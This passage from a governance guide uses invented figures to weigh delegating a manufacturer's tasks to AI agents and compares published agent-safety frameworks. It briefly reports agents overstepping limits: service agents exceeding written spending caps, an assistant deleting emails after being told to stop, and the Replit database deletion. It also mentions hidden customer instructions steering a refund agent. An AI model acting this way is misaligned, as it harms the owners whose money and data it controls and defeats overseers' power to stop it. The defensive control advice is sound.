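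The trial also grades the work of the manufacturer's own clerks, because they are the right comparison for the agent. The formula should likewise count the cost of errors for both. If one invoice in 1,000 goes out with an error that costs $300, mistakes account for $0.30 of the clerk's $4.00 cost per invoice. When missed errors become more expensive, the clerk's cost rises along with the agent's, so the agent stops saving money when a missed error costs about $713, rather than $610. If clerks can change suppliers' bank details, the $4.00 should also include the expected cost of their rare disasters.

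An agent and a team of clerks can have the same error rate but cause different losses. Five clerks will probably misread different invoices, but five copies of an agent may all make the same mistake because they share a model and instructions. If the agent misunderstands a new supplier's invoice format, it may get every invoice from that supplier wrong until somebody notices. The trial should record which invoices went wrong as well as how many, so that the company can keep that supplier's invoices with a clerk.

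## Deciding whether to delegate, with worked examples

The manufacturer shouldn't use an agent to match invoices if the agent's account can delete the ledger, even if a trial shows that it does the job more cheaply than a clerk. Failing certain checks should rule out delegation, however well the agent does on the others.

The table lists the checks in an order a manager can follow. Some evidence supports each step, but nobody has tested whether organisations that follow the whole procedure have fewer accidents.

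| Step | Question | If the answer is no |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Does anyone need this work? | Stop doing it |
| 2 | Can someone write down what a correct result is? | A person keeps the task, though an agent may gather material |
| 3 | Do the steps vary too much for a script? | Write the script |
| 4 | Once the agent has lost all the access it doesn't need, is serious irreversible harm out of its reach? | No acting agent until someone repairs this |
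| 5 | Does software enforce every limit whose breach would cost too much to fix, even if outside text misleads the agent? | Enforce the limit, or have a person take that action |
| 6 | Can staff find out what the agent did, for whom, and how to reverse it? | No acting agent until someone repairs this |
| 7 | Can a named person stop the agent quickly, at any hour it runs? | No acting agent until someone can |
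| 8 | Does an acting agent cost less than a person, or than an agent that drafts for a person, once checks and errors are included? | Choose the cheapest |

The first question, whether the task is worth doing at all, comes from *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance by the Australian Signals Directorate and five cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and Britain. The guidance advises organisations to consider reducing or eliminating low-value processes, which may be less risky than giving them to an agent. For example, paying for an agent to write a weekly report that nobody reads wastes money, even if the agent writes it perfectly.

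The first three questions take minutes to answer, but the last requires a trial that may take weeks. The company should also make repairs before the trial, so that it tests the agent it will run.

### Conditions that rule out an acting agent

Any of four conditions rules out letting an agent act until someone fixes the problem: the agent could do serious, irreversible harm; there is no usable record of what it does; nobody can define the result it should produce; or nobody can stop it. The company can estimate the cost of most other weaknesses, such as a high error rate, slow checking, or mistakes that take a clerk an hour to correct.

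The word "serious" matters because many irreversible mistakes, such as most mistaken emails, do little damage. A company can set the threshold for serious harm beforehand as a sum of money, such as the largest loss it could absorb without delaying wages. Its own losses are a poor measure of harm that falls mainly on other people, as when an agent publishes medical records, so it should treat such harm as above the threshold.

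Good average performance can't make up for any of the four. If nobody can define a correct result, the agent has no meaningful error rate. If the records are unusable, staff count only the errors they happen to notice, so the true error rate may be 5% when the recorded rate is 1%.

An agent's average performance mostly reflects ordinary tasks, rather than the rare hazards that could cause irreversible harm. In the rebuilt incidents, GPT-5.6-luna tended to fail on a given hazard either nearly every time or never. An agent could therefore complete 10,000 tasks correctly because a hazard never came up, then fail the first time it did. Those successes are evidence that the hazard is rare, but they don't show how the agent would handle it.

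Savings also can't pay for a loss that closes the company. Suppose an agent saves $25,000 a year, the company has $300,000 in the bank, and an accident would cost $500,000, which is twenty years of savings. If the accident happens at the end of the third year, the company has only $375,000 to pay for it and will never collect the other seventeen years of savings.

If nobody can stop the agent, the damage from an error has no limit. Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata, an engineer who has written about agents that respond to technical faults, told TechTarget that an agent can make one wrong decision and then make things worse by acting on it (*When AI agents go rogue*, 2026).

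Insurers can price the risk of a house fire because they have records of a great many fires. The manufacturer has no comparable record for its agent, so it can't price the agent's risk in the same way. Repairs also often take little work, such as an afternoon spent creating a new account. Where a repair would be very expensive and the company could absorb the worst loss, the harm is below the threshold and belongs in the cost estimate.

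*CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) proposes a similar rule for deciding whether a company's agent is ready for live use. An assessor scores the agent from 0 to 4 on twelve dimensions, including authority, tool safety, audit and business value. The agent should score at least 3 on every high-risk dimension. A score of 3 means that software enforces the control while the agent runs. A high score for business value doesn't compensate for a low one on audit.

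The next four examples apply the procedure to tasks at the manufacturer. All their figures are invented.

### Nightly reformatting of invoices: use fixed automation

Every night, the manufacturer has to convert the day's invoices from the format its ordering system produces to the one its accounts package accepts. It handles 20,000 invoices a year. The fields are always the same, and a correct result is easy to define because every amount, date and account number must match the original.

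The answer to the third question decides this case. The steps never vary, so a script can do the work. A developer would charge $3,000 to write it and $500 a year to maintain it, or $4,500 over three years. An agent at $0.10 an invoice would cost $6,000 over the same period. With an error rate of 0.2%, it would also get 40 invoices wrong each year.

The company could still use an agent to write the script. A developer would then review and test it once, and the same code would run every night. The company could also ask the supplier of the ordering system whether the system can export the right format, which would eliminate the task.

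The answer would change if the invoices came from hundreds of suppliers, each with its own layout, and some arrived as photographs. A developer could not write a rule for every layout, but an agent could extract the fields, and a script could check that the line items add up to the total before anything entered the accounts.

### Replies to supplier queries: the agent drafts and a person sends

The supplier-query agent now has its own account, which can open only the records of the supplier it is answering. Staff can trace its actions and switch it off. None of the four conditions rules out delegating the task, so the decision depends on cost.

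The most expensive mistake is a wrong commitment, such as a promise to pay for boxes that the company never ordered. Suppose the agent makes a wrong commitment in 4% of its replies, and each costs $150 on average. A clerk who checks the drafts catches 80% of these mistakes and corrects the wording as she reads.

| Who does it | Clerk's time | Agent | Wrong commitments sent | Cost per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
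| A clerk alone | 8 minutes, $4.00 | – | 0.2% × $150 = $0.30 | $4.30 |
| The agent drafts, a clerk checks and sends | 3 minutes, $1.50 | $0.30 | 4% × 20% × $150 = $1.20 | $3.00 |
| The agent alone | – | $0.30 | 4% × $150 = $6.00 | $6.30 |

Drafting is the cheapest arrangement, provided the agent's account can't send the drafts. Legal disputes should still go straight to a person.

The agent working alone would become cheaper than drafting if its rate of wrong commitments fell below 1.25%, because at that rate both cost the same:

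*$0.30 + 0.0125 × $150 = $1.80 + 0.0125 × 0.2 × $150 ≈ $2.18.*

Even with the current model, the manufacturer could let the agent send some replies without a clerk checking them. When a supplier asks only for the payment date of an approved invoice, the agent could choose the invoice and a fixed template, and ordinary software could fill in the date from the accounts system. The agent couldn't invent a commitment because it wouldn't write any of the text. A clerk would continue to check all other replies.

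### Customer refunds under $50: the agent acts within limits

The manufacturer also sells boxes to small shops through its website. About 20 customers a day ask for a refund because boxes arrived damaged, and the average claim is $20. The agent checks the message, photograph and order, then either pays the refund or passes the claim to a clerk. The agent can't reject a claim, because a spending limit doesn't protect customers who are wrongly refused a refund.

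The refund tool enforces the other limits. It pays only to the card the customer used for the order, keeps the total for each order under $50, and stops when the day's refunds would exceed $600. It then alerts the accounts manager, and the remaining customers wait until the next day.

A refund is as hard to reverse as any other payment. The daily total decides the matter by limiting how much the company can lose:

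*largest loss = daily total × days until someone stops the agent*

If a test shows that staff notice a run of wrong refunds within two days, a limit of $600 a day keeps the largest loss to $1,200, whether the agent misreads photographs or follows instructions a customer has hidden in a message. The company can easily absorb that loss. If nobody checked for 30 days, the same limit would allow a loss of $18,000.

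The agent also has to save money. It costs $0.20 a claim, and it pays 5% of claims wrongly, which adds an average of $1.00 a claim. Having a clerk read five claims a day, at two minutes each, adds another $0.25, for a total of $1.45 a claim. If a clerk handled every claim, the cost would be $2.90 a claim, including her own mistakes. The agent therefore saves $1.45 a claim, or $29 a day.

If the daily total existed only in the agent's instructions, the agent should go back to preparing refunds for a clerk to approve. The five service agents in the compensation experiment also had a written cap, and most runs exceeded it. Once the software enforces the total, the manufacturer could raise the limit for each order to $200 without increasing the most it could lose in a day, though three large claims would then use up the daily total.

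### Removing unused cloud resources: do not delegate yet

The manufacturer's website and ordering system run in a cloud account with about 400 servers, disks and databases. The bill is $12,000 a month, and roughly $1,500 of it seems to pay for things nobody uses. An engineer suggests having an agent find and delete them once a month.

The only account available for the agent can delete anything, including the live ordering database and its backups. Losing both would cost the company about $400,000. That risk rules out letting the agent delete servers itself, even if it has identified the unused ones correctly in every trial.

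The task also isn't clearly defined. A server that runs only for the annual stocktake looks unused for eleven months, so the agent can't rely on recent activity to decide what to delete.

Waiting a month for repairs costs $1,500 in savings. To justify starting a month early, the chance of losing the database in that month's clean-up would have to be below

*$1,500 / $400,000 = 0.375%.*

By the rule of three, the company would need about 800 clean runs to show that the risk was that low.

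Three repairs would change the answer. First, an engineer creates an account for the agent that can read usage figures and switch off servers on an approved list, but can't delete anything. Second, someone moves the backups to a separate cloud account that the agent can't open, and restores the database from them to prove they work. Third, every resource gets a named owner who can confirm that nobody needs it. At $6,000, the repairs would pay for themselves in four months. The agent could then switch off servers itself, and a script could delete each one after its owner agreed.

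The company can still get some of the savings in the meantime. An agent with read-only access can list likely candidates for removal, and an engineer can check and remove them by hand.

### A company that sorted its own tasks

Dayos, a Singapore company that sells automation software, sorted its internal IT requests in a similar way. It scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. The case study appears in the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

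The agent handles about 60% of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, it finds the likely cause and proposes a fix, which an engineer must approve. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10%, which include security changes and new releases of live software. The manufacturer's cloud clean-up would probably belong in this last group.

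Dayos put access requests in the first group because it considers them fully reversible, which looks doubtful. A company can withdraw access granted by mistake, but it can't undo what someone read in the meantime. Requests for access to payroll or customer records would be safer with an engineer's approval. Dayos also has an interest in presenting the project as a success, since it built the agent on the platform it sells. It reports saving $121,000 a year in licence fees for its old ticketing system, but the case study gives no error rate.

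### What published guidance recommends

Other organisations have published advice on which tasks to give an agent. OWASP (2025), a community project on software security, worked with more than 100 experts to list the ten most critical risks for agents. Microsoft's *Decide when Copilot or an agent is the right tool* is a short guide for people who use its office assistant. The table compares these two with Singapore's framework, the joint guidance from the six agencies, and CAGE-1.

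| Source | Main advice on delegation | Status |
|---|---|---|
| IMDA | Weigh the benefits against the likelihood and impact of harm, and decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable | Voluntary government framework |
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | Government advice |
| OWASP | Reduce ten kinds of security risk, and give agents no more autonomy than a task needs | Expert guidance |
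| Sure | Allow live use only when software enforces the controls on high-risk dimensions | One author's proposal |
| Microsoft | Consider how repetitive the task is, the impact of an error, how easily someone would spot it, and how urgent the work is | A vendor's advice to users |

None of the five is legally binding. Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* notes that organisations remain legally accountable for their agents even though the framework is voluntary. The six agencies say their guidance is general and should not be treated as legal advice, and Sure says CAGE-1 is neither a certification nor a regulatory safe harbour. A company can therefore follow all five and still be liable for a wrong payment or a leaked file.

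Privacy law and its own contracts do bind the company, as does the EU's AI Act where it applies. The Act's legal duties include human oversight for high-risk systems. A customer could also make any of the five documents binding by writing it into a contract.

IMDA, the six agencies and Sure all recommend narrow access, good records and human approval for actions with serious consequences. Sotiropoulos (2026), one of the leaders of the OWASP project, tells companies in the slide presentation *Agentic Security* not to run agents without telemetry (automatic monitoring data). TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* describes the project's principle of "least agency", which extends least privilege from an agent's access to its freedom to act. IMDA and the six agencies also advise considering simpler alternatives to an agent, which supports using a script for the nightly invoices.

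They disagree about how much risk an organisation may take. The $50 refunds involve money and customers' details, so a strict reader of the six agencies' guidance would refuse to delegate them. But the agencies also explain how to get human approval for high-stakes actions, which would be unnecessary if AI agents did only low-risk work. The agencies may mean that organisations should start with low-risk tasks, as their conclusion advises, although they use the word "only" in their introduction.

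IMDA is more permissive. It lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need approval, but it also describes having a person approve only payments above a set amount. One of its case studies covers a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director sets a ceiling on the total transfer, and secure hardware blocks anything outside the agent's authority.

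IMDA's approach works better for the refunds because the enforced cap on total refunds limits the loss whether or not anyone calls the task low-risk. For the cloud account, both approaches give the same answer.

The sources also differ on how much protection a human check provides. Microsoft relies heavily on users to review what the agent produces. CAGE-1 gives a control that depends on human review only 1 out of 4. The evidence on tired approvers supports a low score, but 1 seems too low for supplier replies, where no software can reliably recognise a bad promise.

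Microsoft's question about how easily someone would spot an error is useful, because a hidden error can repeat for weeks. But Microsoft's four criteria don't cover what the agent's account can access. An engineer who applied them to the cloud clean-up might assume the worst outcome was losing an idle server and conclude that the task was routine. Microsoft also suggests asking Copilot whether to automate a task. Copilot may point out a risk the user missed, but it may not have the information that the account can delete the backups. The six agencies want the people who design or operate an agent, not the agent itself, to decide when it needs approval.

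OWASP's list concentrates on attacks, so it is most useful for checking what an agent will read and install, and less helpful with accidents. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025) gives the Replit deletion as an example of a "rogue agent". Sotiropoulos's slides also describe the deleted database as Replit's own, although it belonged to a customer. A reviewer who accepted the "rogue agent" label might look for a misbehaving model and not check whether the test and live systems shared a database.

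### The case for bolder use

Microsoft warns that delegating too little can limit the value of automation. IMDA describes an agent from the Singapore company Cyber Sierra that fills in security questionnaires for a financial institution in Hong Kong. The job used to take more than 100 hours of staff time, and the agent does it in 15 minutes. Even if staff spent ten hours checking the answers, the institution would save about 90 hours.

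A long assessment can also cost more than the harm it might prevent. Sure suggests a 90-day plan for a company's first two or three agents. If the manufacturer delayed its refund agent for 90 days, it would lose

*90 × $29 = $2,610*

in savings, which is more than twice the $1,200 that the agent could lose before someone stopped it. Sure does allow lighter evidence for agents that can do little harm, and the refund agent is a good candidate.

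Another argument for bolder use is that staff may use agents whether or not the company approves. A clerk who can't get permission may install an agent under her own login. The agent then runs without the limits and records the company would have required. A strict policy could therefore make accidents more likely if it leads staff to hide their use of agents.

These are good reasons to decide quickly, especially about low-risk tasks. The pharmaceutical company MSD, another of IMDA's case studies, gives agents with little autonomy a lighter review than those with more. The manufacturer could similarly take no more than a day to approve any agent that only reads a few harmless files and writes drafts. It could also offer staff an approved agent that has its own account with limited access, so they have less reason to install one themselves.

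Existing use by staff and the benefits of agents are weak reasons to ignore a condition that rules an agent out. If staff are already running agents with access to the live cloud account, the company has an urgent reason to restrict that access. Approving those agents would leave the database just as easy to delete. Companies can also get much of the benefit without letting an agent act. In the supplier example, AI drafting saves $1.30 a reply compared with a clerk working alone, and a read-only agent can find most of the unused servers.

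A company probably learns to use agents well only by using them, but staff can learn a lot from drafts and from trials in a copy of the system. GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, introduced coding agents to its own staff first, on lower-risk systems and without connections to outside tools. This gave developers early access while limiting the damage a mistake could do. GovTech is now using what it learned to extend the agents to other agencies.

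### Who owns the decision

One named person should be responsible for each decision to delegate. In another example from IMDA's framework, the accounting firm PwC Singapore has a "use case owner" who confirms that an agent for drafting reports serves a real business need, and who remains accountable for the agent's responsible use. A risk team advises on controls, a technical team builds and monitors the agent, and the people who use the drafts review them.

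The manufacturer's accounts manager should own the decision about the refund agent, because she understands the work and will have to deal with wrong payments. The IT department can confirm that the daily total works, but it can't judge how many wrong refunds the company should tolerate. The clerk who reads the daily sample shouldn't own the decision either, because she can't change the agent's limits or budget.

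The owner's department should bear the losses as well as receive the savings. If the cloud clean-up saved IT money but the sales department bore the cost of a lost database, IT would have a reason to start too early. It also helps if someone with no stake in the savings confirms that a condition that ruled out delegation no longer applies, because the owner may be impatient to begin and accept "we have backups" without seeing anyone restore one.

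Sure recommends recording whether the company has approved, restricted or rejected the agent. A page is enough for most tasks. For the refunds, the page would name the owner and the person who can stop the agent, list the limits and the date someone last tested them, and state the largest loss the company has accepted. It should also include the model version and the trial results, so that the next owner can tell when those results no longer apply.

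### When to suspend a running agent

The approval covers the agent as it was when the company tested it. IMDA advises organisations to define in advance which changes should trigger a review, and the six agencies recommend reducing an agent's autonomy or access after failures. These four events should suspend the refund agent's power to act:

| Event | Why it matters | Before the agent acts again |
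|---|---|---|
| A new model | The trial measured a different one | Repeat the trial cases |
| New access or a new tool | The worst possible outcome may have changed | Repeat the access inventory and try the forbidden actions |
| An action that nobody can explain | The same fault may be affecting other refunds | Find the cause, or remove the access that made the action possible |
| Fewer human corrections, for reasons nobody has checked | People may have stopped looking | Plant some wrong cases and see who notices |

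A planned change of model needn't interrupt the work, because the company can test the new version in a copy of the system while the old version continues to pay refunds. If the vendor changes the model without notice, the company has to suspend the agent, so before it signs the contract it should ask for a fixed version or advance notice of changes. The company can give small changes to the wording of the instructions a lighter review, as IMDA suggests.

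Managers can easily mistake a fall in corrections for good news. Suppose the clerk who checks supplier replies corrected 12% of the drafts in March but only 3% in June. The correction rate is

*correction rate = error rate × share of errors caught.*

In March, the agent made errors in 15% of drafts and she caught 80% of the errors. The June figure could mean that the agent's error rate had fallen to 3.75% and she still caught 80%, or that the error rate was still 15% and she now caught only 20%. The monthly report would be the same in both cases, but the first would be a reason to give the agent more freedom and the second a reason to suspend it.

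Ten planted errors would usually distinguish the two. A clerk who still catches 80% should find about eight, and one who catches 20% should find about two. IMDA also recommends tracking how long people take to respond, because very quick approvals may mean they aren't reading. If the clerk has stopped reading, the company should give her fewer drafts to check, and only then let the agent send any replies alone again.

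To suspend an agent, someone should disable its account or credentials. Telling it to stop isn't enough, as Summer Yue found when her assistant kept deleting emails. The named person should practise this on a test agent, including at night if the real one runs then, and time how long it takes. Stopping an agent halfway through a task can leave a refund paid but not recorded in the accounts, so someone also has to check its unfinished work.

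A company that suspends an agent needs people who can take over its work. IMDA warns that staff may forget how to do a critical process by hand after agents have done it for a while. A manager who knows that nobody else can handle refunds will be reluctant to suspend the agent, even after it does something nobody can explain. If a clerk processes a few refund claims from start to finish each week, the company will still have someone who can do the work when the agent is suspended.
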